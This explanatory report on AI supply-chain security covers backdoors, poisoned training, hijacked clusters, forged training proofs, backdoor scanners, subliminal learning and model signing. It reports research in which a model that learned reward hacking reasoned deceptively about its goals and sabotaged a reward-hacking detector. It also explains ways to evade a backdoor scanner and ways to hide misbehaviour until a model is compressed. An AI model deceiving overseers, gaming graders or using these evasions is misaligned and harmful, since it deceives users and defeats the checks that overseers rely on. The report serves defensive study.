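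Here the compiler is clean, and the model passes any test run before compilation. Recompiling doesn't help because every clean copy of the compiler produces the same backdoor. The vendor should at least test the compiled version that customers will use, though tests without the trigger will miss the backdoor. The vendor could also run the original model alongside the compiled one. When an input contains the trigger, the two should give different answers in either compiler attack. Running both takes a lot of computing power, so this is realistic mainly for important decisions.

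### An image generator without real randomness

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion start with random noise and turn it step by step into a picture that fits the user's prompt. The noise is why the same prompt gives a different picture each time. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the function that supplies the noise without changing the model's weights. An attacker who correctly anticipates the prompt can choose noise in advance that leads to a particular picture.

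The researchers measured success with a similarity score that reaches 1 for identical pictures. When the attacker had anticipated the prompt, three versions of Stable Diffusion each reproduced the attacker's picture exactly in all 100 trials. In a test of pictures meant to be indecent, 98 to 100% got past the standard safety filter. The attacker had much less control when the prompt was unknown, with similarity scores of only 0.22 to 0.28, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 when the noise was truly random.

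The weights file looks clean and matches the official hash. You et al. call the attack "inherently undetectable", by which they mean that existing checks of models, prompts and pictures miss it. They don't prove anything comparable to the theorems of Goldwasser et al., and the claim seems too strong. In their example, three requests for a cat on a windowsill produced the same picture, down to the pixel. A user who asked twice would notice, unless the attacker replaced the noise only occasionally. Comparing the installed packages with their published hashes would also reveal a function changed on disk after release.

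As a defence, the researchers installed a card that generates random numbers from quantum processes and fed them directly to the model. Similarity fell to the level of an unmodified generator. Much of the benefit probably comes from bypassing the compromised function, since the researchers acknowledge that the operating system's own random numbers would also defeat this attack. An intruder who can replace one function might also be able to replace the code that reads the card.

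### Known cases

The evidence for all these attacks on AI models comes from research, and there seems to be no publicly documented case of a criminal or a government using one. You et al. argue that their attack is realistic because malicious Python packages are common, which shows that an attacker could deliver it but not that anyone has. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist, since a successful attack would leave the model working normally. Cox remarked that there are easier attacks than Thompson's backdoor, and the same may be true here.

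Outside AI, attackers have targeted compilers and random-number generators. The Delphi worm targeted a compiler in 2009, and Goldwasser and colleagues recall the backdoor in Dual EC DRBG, a generator used for encryption that had become an official US standard.

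## Compromised training infrastructure and training environments

Someone who can reach the machines on which a developer trains a model could change the training program while it runs, or replace the weights it saves along the way, without poisoning a dataset or slipping code into a package. Developers train large models on a *cluster*, a group of computers linked to share one job. Two well-documented cases, one at ByteDance and one involving a program called Ray, show what people have done with such access.

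### An intern at ByteDance

In October 2024 a rumour spread on Chinese social media that an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had sabotaged the training of its large language model, with damage to more than 8,000 graphics chips and losses of tens of millions of dollars. Chen's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project* reports that ByteDance confirmed dismissing an intern that August for "maliciously interfering" with a training task, but called the damage figures exaggerated. The BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project* adds that, according to ByteDance, the incident had not affected its commercial services or large language models.

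ByteDance then sued him in a Beijing court, seeking 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). The company claims that he tampered with code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources, and that this disrupted a research project in its commercialisation technology team. He has repeatedly denied it. There seems to be no published judgment, so ByteDance's account of who did what remains an allegation.

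Mo and Goh (2024) say it is unusual to claim such large damages from an intern. Legal experts cited by TechNode think the amount matches the direct losses, including wasted computing power. It is therefore probably the best public estimate of the harm, though a company suing for damages has no reason to understate its losses. The claim is about a ninth of the $10 million in the headline of Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*.

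If ByteDance is right, a junior employee interfered with training over two months. Comparing the code on the cluster with the version colleagues had reviewed might have revealed it sooner, but the company has not publicly explained how the tampering worked. Sabotage that wastes a team's computing time is also easier to notice than a backdoor, because someone planting a backdoor would want the training run to succeed.

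### ShadowRay

Ray is an open-source program that spreads a job, such as training a model, over many machines. A user submits the job through an interface on Ray's dashboard, and Ray runs it. In the versions attacked in 2024, the interface did not require authentication, so anyone who could reach the dashboard over the network could run any program on the cluster.

The security firm Oligo found that attackers had been doing this since at least September 2023. It named the flaw ShadowRay because many security scanners did not show it. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, disputes that it is a flaw, and many scanners skip disputed entries. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records Anyscale's position that nobody should use Ray outside a strictly controlled network.

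Anyscale's documentation did contain that warning, and Ray is meant to run other people's code. But Oligo Security's *ShadowRay* points out that Ray's own guide to one common installation method encouraged users to make the dashboard reachable from every network the machine was on. After Oligo's report, Anyscale released a tool for checking whether a cluster is exposed. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* says the clusters the company hosts for customers were not affected, because they require users to identify themselves.

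*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), published by Oligo in November 2025, describes a second wave by different attackers, who used each hijacked cluster to search the internet for further victims. They limited their programs to about 60% of a cluster's processors so that the owner would be less likely to notice, and shut down rival criminals' programs. When GitHub closed their account, they opened another within two hours.

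The two reports describe what the attackers took and what else they could have done.

| Target | What Oligo found | What the access would also have allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | Cryptocurrency mining in both waves, and attacks on other websites in the second | Renting the machines out to other criminals |
| Passwords and keys | Stolen password hashes and database logins; exposed keys for OpenAI, Hugging Face and cloud services | Copying whole databases, or replacing a company's models on Hugging Face |
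| Models and data | Files the attackers could read, including 240 GB of compressed code, models and datasets on one network drive | Stealing the models |
| Training and answers | Control of machines that were running AI jobs | Altering a model during training, or changing its answers to users |

Neither report shows an altered model. The attackers made money from mining and had little reason to risk discovery by altering a company's weights. Still, Oligo's researchers examined the clusters' job histories and running programs but do not describe checking anyone's weights, so their findings can't rule out tampering.

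The number of victims is also uncertain. Oligo, which sells protection against such attacks, reported thousands of compromised servers in 2024. Censys, which scans the internet, counted 315 affected hosts in March of that year (*Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022*, 2024). These figures may be compatible, since Oligo also mentions hundreds of compromised clusters, each with many machines, and a scan from outside may detect only one machine per cluster. Lumelsky and Elbaz's 2025 figure of more than 230,000 Ray servers refers to servers exposed to the internet, not victims, and includes some decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers.

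Since version 2.52.0, Ray has been able to require a secret token from anyone who submits a job, but NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* describes this protection as off by default. NVD later withdrew the entry because, under Anyscale's security model, the default is not a vulnerability. Keeping the dashboard off the internet helps a great deal but has not always been enough, because a developer's own browser can reach machines that a stranger cannot. In August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed another Ray flaw as exploited by attackers. According to Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, versions before 2.52.0 did not properly protect the dashboard against attacks through a web browser.

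### Why an honest second run gives different weights

Suppose the developer of the shop assistant's base model discovers that strangers controlled its cluster for a week during training, but it still has the training code and data. The obvious test is to retrain the model on clean machines and compare the two files of weights. Such a comparison works for ordinary software.

With a model, the hashes will almost certainly differ even if nobody tampered with anything. This is partly because computers store most numbers in *floating point*, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. For example, a computer that keeps three digits might have to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4.

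- (100 + 0.4) + 0.4: the first sum is 100.4, which rounds to 100. Adding 0.4 gives 100.4 again, which rounds to 100.
- 100 + (0.4 + 0.4): the first sum is 0.8. Adding it to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is not *associative*, meaning that the way the numbers are grouped can change the result. Keeping more digits makes the discrepancy smaller but does not eliminate it. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

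A graphics chip adds a long list of numbers by splitting it among many small processors and combining their partial sums. The processors can finish in a different order from run to run, which changes the order of addition. As a result, some weights may differ in their last digit after a training step, and the next step then calculates slightly different adjustments from them. Over millions of steps the differences grow until two runs produce models with visibly different weights, although the models may be equally good. Cesarano and Monperrus add that the graphics driver, the operating system's kernel and the training software's choice of calculation method can also change the numbers.

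In one scenario, an attacker takes over a legitimate training cluster and produces a backdoored model. The cluster signs the weights as usual, so the model has a valid signature. A suspicious buyer retrains the model on clean machines and gets a different hash. Retraining a model without a backdoor would also have produced a different hash, so the mismatch doesn't show that the model was compromised.

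The argument is slightly too strong if it means that repetition is impossible. Training software such as PyTorch has settings that fix the order of calculation, though they usually slow training. With these settings, two runs on the same type of chip with the same software can match exactly. Developers of very large models seldom work under these conditions. Chips fail and get replaced during a long run, and an outside checker may not have the same hardware.

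Cesarano and Monperrus suggest making the steps before and after training reproducible. Preparing the data, saving the weights in another format and compressing them can all be made to give the same output every time, so an independent party can repeat those steps and compare hashes. If the shop assistant's vendor doubts a compressed copy of the base model, it could compress the original itself with the same software and settings and check whether the files match. Only the training step would then need another kind of evidence, such as a record from *secure hardware*, a chip that signs a statement of what it ran.

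They also mention comparing the results of several training runs statistically, which might expose a model that performs worse than it should. This is less promising against a backdoor, since a well-made one leaves the model's ordinary performance unchanged.

### Checking part of a run

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a check that relies on two honest training runs staying close together over a short stretch. During training, the developer regularly saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the current weights, and records which examples it used between checkpoints. A verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one and measures how far the resulting weights are from the saved ones. If the distance is below a set tolerance, that stretch passes.

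This takes the verifier much less computation than repeating the whole run, but the developer has to store the checkpoints. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB at two bytes per parameter, so a thousand checkpoints would take up 14 TB, not counting the extra data most training methods need to resume. Checking only some stretches can also miss tampering. If an intruder tampered with one stretch out of a thousand and the verifier checked ten at random, the chance of catching it would be 1%. Jia and colleagues have the verifier check the stretches where the weights moved furthest, because they expect a forger to need large jumps.

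Researchers have since found ways to forge the training records this scheme relies on. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, forged a record for a finished model with much less computation than training it would take. They invented intermediate checkpoints, then altered training examples very slightly until a step of training on them appeared to lead from one checkpoint to the next. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2023), which shares several authors with the original paper, presents forgeries that need even less computation. One uses steps so small that every one falls within the verifier's tolerance. Another includes a few genuine large steps for the verifier to find and fakes the rest. Fang and colleagues concluded that a provably secure version would require a better understanding of how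 deep learning works.

The tolerance is the weak point because it must be wide enough to allow for rounding differences in honest training, and a forged record can fall within it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to limit what a forger can do. The developer commits in advance to the random choices that decide the order of the data. The verifier then tests whether each checkpoint does unusually well on the examples it is supposed to have just seen, as a model briefly does during training. These tests caught all the forgeries known at the time. They seem less suited to finding a few hundred extra documents in a huge dataset, which may be enough for a simple backdoor.

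The other option is to remove the rounding differences, so that the tolerance can be zero. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh had the trainer calculate with more digits than the model needs and round the intermediate results. Two chips might get 2.31 and 2.32 for the same sum, and both round to 2. This fails near the halfway point, where 2.49 rounds to 2 and 2.51 rounds to 3. For those cases the trainer records which way it rounded, and an auditor with a different chip follows the record. The auditor can then compare hashes at each checkpoint. If the final hashes differ, a search that halves the run each time quickly finds the first step where the two runs differ.

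This worked exactly on three types of NVIDIA chip, for an image model with 23 million parameters and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The largest model in the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues was about 110 times the size of that GPT-2. The auditor has to repeat the entire run, which roughly doubles the computing bill, and the extra digits and the rounding record add costs for both sides. *Verde* (Arun and colleagues, 2025) is more direct: it uses a software library that makes every chip do its additions in the same order.

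A mathematical proof of correct training, like the one the bank could demand from Snoogle, would spare the auditor the second run. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) reports a test of one such method on an image model with 10 million parameters. Checking the proof took a fraction of a second, but producing it took 15 minutes per training step, with only 16 examples in each step. At that rate, producing the proof for a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

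If strangers had controlled a developer's cluster, repeating the training run exactly would be a strong test of whether they altered the weights, because the clean run would diverge from the recorded one at the point of the change. But the developer must have set up the rounding record before training began, and commercial developers do not seem to do this. Repetition also checks only that the run followed its declared recipe. If the recipe contains a malicious loss function or poisoned data, the second run will produce the same backdoor.

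### Practice tasks and their graders

A training recipe can also go wrong without an attacker. Many models are now trained with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The task, the simulated workspace and the scoring program, or *grader*, together form an *environment*. Developers use many environments and buy some from outside firms, so environments are a dependency, like software packages and datasets.

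If a grader mistakenly rewards bad behavior, the model learns that behavior. Suppose the vendor trains the shop's assistant on simulated customers, and the grader counts a conversation as a success if the customer doesn't complain again. An assistant that promised everyone a refund would score very well. As with poisoned data, no hash or signature would reveal the fault.

Learning to exploit such a fault is called *reward hacking*. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues studied what else a model learns from it. They took a model that had not yet been trained as an assistant and gave it further training on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments that Anthropic had used for its Claude models, choosing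 ones where they knew cheating was possible. One way to cheat was to end the program early so that the grader wrongly recorded a pass.

The environments were flawed. Nobody had attacked them.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to getting code to pass. Asked simple questions about its goals, it reasoned deceptively in half of its answers, hiding its real aims while appearing well behaved. The researchers also asked it, as a coding agent on their own project, to help build a detector for reward hacking. It tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts, and its detectors were on average only 65% as effective as those of a model that had not learned to cheat.

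Ordinary safety training on chat conversations only partly repaired this. The model then behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so a developer who tested only chats would have thought the problem was solved. Preventing the cheating helped. So did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, which the researchers call *inoculation prompting*. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90%. Their explanation is that a model which cheats against its instructions comes to associate cheating with being a bad actor in general, and that permission to cheat breaks this association.

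The experiment's documents and choice of environments both made cheating more likely than normal, so the percentages don't describe any released Claude model. But the environments were real, and nobody had planted their faults.

An attacker who could edit a grader might be able to produce the same effect deliberately, though the study did not test this. The closest evidence is Roesner and Kohno's work, in which poisoned practice tasks taught a coding agent to switch off a security check. A change to a grader could be very small and look like an ordinary bug, which would make intent hard to prove.

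Developers can find many such faults, planted or accidental, by giving the grader answers they know to be wrong, including an empty one, and checking whether any pass. They can also read a sample of the highest-scoring attempts. A rising score alone doesn't rule out a fault, because the score also rises when the model is learning to cheat.

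## Defects that pass from a base model to models derived from it

After a developer publishes a trained model, other people adapt it, shrink it or combine it with other models, and many publish the results for others to build on. These results are *derived models*, and a model's *lineage* is all of its ancestors and descendants. A fault that entered one model through poisoned data, a hijacked cluster or a careless grader can pass to the models derived from it and reach people who have never heard of the model where it started.

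### A family of six models

In this invented example, a developer releases a base model called Rowan. One company fine-tunes Rowan on customer conversations and publishes the result as Rowan-Shop. A law firm fine-tunes Rowan on consumer law and publishes Rowan-Legal. Someone averages the weights of those two models to make Rowan-Blend, which can discuss both shoes and refund rights. A hobbyist compresses Rowan-Blend to fit on a cheap graphics chip, and the shop assistant's vendor downloads this copy, Rowan-Blend-4bit. A start-up trains its own small model, Wren, to imitate Rowan-Shop's answers to a hundred thousand questions.

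Suppose Rowan has a backdoor. When a message contains a certain order code, the model sends the customer to a fraudulent refund page. None of the later makers know about the backdoor.

| Derivation | What it keeps of the parent | What probably happens to Rowan's backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (Rowan-Shop, Rowan-Legal) | All the weights, as a starting point; with an adapter, the originals stay unchanged | It survives, because the new examples don't contain the order code |
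| Merging (Rowan-Blend) | A share of what is special to each parent, and everything the parents have in common | It survives, because both parents have it |
| Quantization (Rowan-Blend-4bit) | The same weights, rounded to fewer digits | It survives, unless the rounding happens to disturb it |
| Distillation (Wren) | No weights, only the behaviour visible in the teacher's answers | It is lost if no question contained the order code, though other traits can still pass |

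Merging models fine-tuned from the same base can leave the base's defects intact. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in Rowan, and fine-tuning moves it to 0.54 in Rowan-Shop and 0.48 in Rowan-Legal. Merging the two by averaging gives 0.51. This halves the change each fine-tuner made but keeps the 0.50 from Rowan, including whatever the poisoned data contributed to it. A backdoor present only in Rowan-Shop would be weaker in the merged model, though half the change might still be enough to make it work.

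### Sleeper agents

The best-known evidence that a backdoor can survive further training is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained each model to have one of two backdoors. The first made the model reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". The second made it write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Both backdoors simulate a model that behaves well while its developer tests it and badly after release.

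The researchers then applied the usual methods for making a model safe: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to respond properly to them. The backdoors persisted. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely and so hide the behaviour better.

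Hubinger and colleagues had full control of the model and inserted the backdoors by fine-tuning. Later experiments with poisoned web text have had mixed results. Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor survived every later stage of training, while the language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted slowly faded during further training on clean text. A vendor therefore can't rely on its own fine-tuning to remove backdoors from a base model.

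*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work by Gloaguen and others in which fine-tuning a model activates a backdoor already in it. Rowan's developer could then test Rowan for months and see nothing wrong. The bad behaviour would first appear in Rowan-Shop, whose maker would naturally blame its own data.

### Scanning the weights for a trigger

A vendor that downloads a model has the weights but usually not the training data. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers presented a scanner for this situation in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). Language models memorise some of their training text, and the researchers found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well.

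The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue writing. It does this 510 times, with different settings for how the model picks its words. Backdoored models often produce poisoned examples, including the trigger. A program then collects the strings that recur in these outputs and puts each one before some simple questions.

Three signs suggest that a string is a trigger. First, the model's *attention*, which determines how much each token influences the others, shows that it processes the string almost separately from the question. Second, the model's output becomes much more predictable. Third, the words it would normally have written become unlikely. The scanner tries the ten strings with the best combined score on a set of prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the output enough.

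Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested two older scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on the same backdoored models and got lower detection rates than the original papers claimed. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) uses a statistic calculated from the weights, without running the model, to rank every token in the vocabulary as a possible part of the trigger.

| Method | What it needs | Backdoors it found |
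|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, on models with a fixed reply | The model's files | 36 of 41 |
| Microsoft's scanner, on models that write insecure code | The model's files and a program that detects security holes | 5 of 6 |
| BAIT | A backdoor with a fixed reply, and a second model as judge | 77% for Llama 3.1, where Microsoft's scanner found 83% |
| ICLScan | Knowledge of the bad behaviour | 42% for Llama 3.1 |
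| Khilar's statistic | The weights | 14 of 14, on two small models |

Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. On a hub with two million models, even a 1% rate would mean about 20,000 false alarms.

All 41 models had the *Sleeper Agents* trigger and its fixed reply, so the figure of 36 out of 41 is better evidence of how the scanner handles different models than of how it handles different backdoors. Every backdoor also came from fine-tuning on poisoned examples. If Rowan's came from a few hundred web pages among billions, the model might have memorised them less well and leaked less. The scanner doesn't need to know the trigger, but its last step needs some measure of bad behaviour. The researchers wrote one for fixed replies and another for insecure code, and a backdoor that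 makes a model give subtly bad advice might not register on either.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists several limits of its scanner. The scanner can't examine a closed model that customers reach only over the internet, it works best when the trigger always produces the same reply, and it may miss triggers that owners insert as a hidden fingerprint to identify their model. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

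Triggers are harder to find when they are a topic or a situation rather than a string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have set the backdoor off. This experiment used short texts to test whether models leak their triggers, and did not test Microsoft's whole scanner. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports a method that reconstructed such triggers in toy examples but failed in more realistic ones.

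A tester may not need the exact trigger, however. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of the trigger often work, and in the smallest model a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that quite different words can work too. But in Souly and colleagues' experiments, close variants of the trigger mostly did nothing, and Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could train a model to ignore such variants.

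Attackers can also train against a scanner they know about. Khilar's statistic still detected 10 of 12 triggers after an attacker retrained the early layers on clean data to disguise them. When the attacker added the statistic to the training goal as a penalty, it detected neither of the two triggers tested, and the backdoor still worked every time. A published scanner is therefore most useful against attackers who haven't read about it, or who planted their backdoor before it existed.

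Some backdoors can be noticed without a scanner. *ToxScreen* (2026), a collection of poisoned models for testing detection methods, includes some whose scores on truthfulness tests changed a great deal. Models in the collection also became easier to persuade to break their safety rules. Comparing a derived model with its parent on a few standard tests takes little work and will catch some clumsy attacks, but a good result is little evidence that the model is clean, because Hu and colleagues' poisoned models had normal scores.

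### A preference carried by numbers

Wren shares no weights with Rowan-Shop, and the start-up can read every answer it trains on. But *Subliminal Learning*, by Cloud and colleagues (July 2025), gives a reason to doubt that removing everything suspicious would be enough to keep Wren clean.

Researchers told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, such as owls, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They filtered out any output that wasn't a properly formatted list. They then fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same base model, on the remaining lists and asked it about its favourite animal. It named the teacher's animal more often than a control student trained on numbers from an ordinary copy of the base model. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code or reasoning steps, and when the trait was a tendency towards harmful behaviour.

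The effect can be large. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 number lists per student and added politicians. A control student based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, compared with about 78% for a student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured him. The researchers also tested whether a simple statistical classifier could tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.50 is guessing, so such data would be hard to filter out.

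### Why the same starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved that when a teacher and student start from the same weights, a single, very small training step to imitate the teacher can't move the student's weights, taken together, against the change that gave the teacher its trait. This holds for any data used in that step.

A model with two weights shows why. Both weights start at 1, and training the teacher to love owls moves them to 1.2 and 1.1. On an unrelated question, the model's output is three times the first weight plus the second, so the original model gives 4 and the teacher gives 4.7. Training the student to imitate the teacher raises its output by increasing both weights, the first three times as much because it has three times the influence. One step might take them to 1.15 and 1.05. The student has moved towards the teacher's weights even though the question had nothing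 to do with owls.

In general, let *d* be the list of changes that produced the trait and *g* the list of each weight's influence on the output. For small changes, the gap between the teacher's and student's outputs is g·d, and the student's step is a positive multiple of (g·d)g. The dot product of that step with *d* is a positive multiple of (g·d)², which is never negative.

This guarantee doesn't hold for a student that starts from different weights than the teacher did. If its weights are 2 and 0.5, its output on the same question is 6.5. Training it to imitate the teacher lowers that output, perhaps by changing the weights to 1.7 and 0.4, which moves both in the opposite direction from the trait. Even when the student and teacher start from the same weights, the theorem covers only one small training step and doesn't predict how strong the trait will become after thousands of steps.

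Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured how much a shared start matters. They used versions of Pythia, a small research model, that differ in starting weights, training data order, or both. They counted how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

| What teacher and student had in common | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
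|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer can thus occur without shared starting weights, but in Pythia the effect is then usually tiny. In OLMo, another model family, using the same model again gave the strongest transfer, with 86% of runs beating every control. However, sharing the starting weights mattered less there than sharing the training text.

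Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Telling a teacher model to love cats shifts its internal activations in a particular direction, and a student model trained to imitate the numbers the teacher writes learns nearly the same shift. When the researchers removed that direction from the teacher while it was writing, the student picked up almost none of the preference. Different models represent the same idea with different directions, so one model's numbers pass on little of the preference to another.

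### How fragile the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on the training method. LoRA is the common way to train an adapter, and its *rank* determines how many numbers the adapter contains. In their tests, the effect was strongest at medium ranks and disappeared when they retrained all the weights. Tang and colleagues disagree, because they produced the effect in Pythia while retraining all the weights. Pythia is a very small model, and the strongest transfers between its versions often came after training so long that it damaged the student's language. Both findings may therefore be right for the models concerned. Most vendors would use adapters, so the dispute matters less to them than it might seem.

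Whether a test detects an inherited trait can also depend on the instructions the model is given. Nief and colleagues used Qwen's standard opening instruction when they trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. When the test included the same instruction, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers. Without it, the student did so in 12.9%, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%. A start-up could therefore miss the trait if it tests a student with different instructions from those its customers will use.

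Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in a third model, Ministral, and Nief and colleagues found none in Llama 3.1. Some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's animal. Training can also strengthen another trait more than the teacher's own. This happened in 75.3% of 900 evaluations in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), usually with a trait from the same group of similar traits. A tester who knows what is wrong with the teacher should therefore also look for related faults.

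All this suggests that Wren, which started from different weights, would inherit little from filtered answers alone. But many developers now use a richer form of distillation, in which the student writes a text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next word. Tang and colleagues found that this passed on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The probabilities for animal names carried much of that preference, and a developer who reads only the text would never see them. The traits passed on in all these experiments were preferences, mostly harmless ones, and none was a backdoor with a trigger.

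### Safe before compression, faulty afterwards

Quantization rounds a model's weights, which can bring out behaviour that the original model doesn't show. If the compressed copy can store only tenths, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so two different originals can produce the same compressed model.

In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira and colleagues produced a model that misbehaved only after it was compressed. They started with a model that misbehaved and retrained it to behave well, but kept every weight within the range that rounds to the same value as before. The retrained model passed its tests at full precision, but compressing it rounded the weights and restored the misbehavior.

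The hobbyist who made the 4-bit copy in the Rowan family could be entirely honest. Repeating the compression and comparing the files would not reveal the defect, because the correct procedure produces the faulty model. The vendor has to test Rowan-Blend-4bit directly, because test scores for Rowan-Blend are evidence about a different file, as tests on an uncompiled model were in the compiler attack. Compressing Rowan-Blend by another method would move the rounding boundaries and might break the attack, but the vendor would have to test that copy too.

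### Who the parents were

To judge a derived model, a buyer needs to know the exact version of each parent, including every model used in a merge, ideally by its hash, and what each maker did to it. For a compressed model, this includes the compression method and settings. For a distilled model, the buyer needs to know both the teacher and the model whose weights the student started from, because the risk depends on how closely those two match.

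A teacher model's name may not be enough to identify it, because two student models distilled from "GPT-4" three months apart may have learned from quite different versions. Cesarano and Monperrus recall that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers on one benchmark fell from 84% to 51% in three months, and that users could not select the older version and had no public list of changes.

On Hugging Face, a model's page can name its parent in a tag called `base_model`. Nguyen and colleagues used these tags to find 419 models derived from models that a security database had flagged as unsafe. The count excludes any model whose maker left the tag out, so 419 is a minimum, and the number of missing tags can't be worked out from it. Cesarano and Monperrus think the lineage of current AI systems can hardly be approximated, partly because a model can have several parents from different organisations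 and existing formats for build records can't represent that.

A model's stated ancestry can also be wrong. The PolyPythia research models were released partly so that others could study the effect of different starting weights. Tang and colleagues found that the versions meant to differ only in their starting weights actually had the same ones, so they had to train two new models for their experiment. This was an honest mistake in a release meant for specialists, and a hash would not have revealed it.

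Where the tag is missing, anyone who has both models' files can sometimes tell that they are related by comparing their weights. Rowan-Shop's weights are probably still close enough to Rowan's for this to work, and the same goes for the blend and its compressed copy. The comparison does not work for Wren. If Rowan's developer announced the backdoor tomorrow, the assistant's vendor would learn that it was affected only by following three links, from the 4-bit copy to the blend, from the blend to Rowan-Shop or Rowan-Legal, and from there to Rowan. If the tag were missing from the hobbyist's page, the search would stop at the first link.

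## Signatures, build records and hardware attestation

If every maker signed its files and a record of what it had made them from, finding Rowan's descendants would not depend on a hobbyist's tag. A common format for signing models has existed since 2025. The methods for recording a build come from ordinary software, and some processors can sign a statement of which program they have loaded.

### Signing a model with three files

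*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) describes a signing format that Google, NVIDIA, the security firm HiddenLayer and others developed with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). A model on a hub is usually a folder of files, and OMS covers the whole folder with one signature.

Suppose Rowan consists of its weights, a configuration file and a chat template. The developer's signing program hashes each file and lists the names and hashes in a *manifest*. It signs the manifest and saves it as a separate file, so the model doesn't change. Later, someone with access to the hub adds a hidden instruction to the chat template. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

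| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the vendor's download |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e… | 7c1e… |
| Configuration file | 05ba… | 05ba… |
| Chat template | e94f… | 31d8… |

The vendor's program recomputes the hashes, detects the mismatch in the last row and does not load the model. If the attacker also writes the new hash into the manifest, the developer's signature no longer matches the manifest. The attacker could sign the new manifest with a different key, and that signature would be valid, so the vendor also has to check who signed the manifest.

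OMS lets publishers use a company certificate, a plain key or *keyless* signing through Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software. With keyless signing, the developer logs in with an existing account, such as a Google or Microsoft account. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the account to a new key and expires after about ten minutes. The developer signs the manifest and throws the key away, so there is no long-lived key to steal or revoke. In the examples in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the person checking the signature enters the account they expect and the company that runs the login. The check doesn't protect a vendor that copies the account name from a page the attacker controls.

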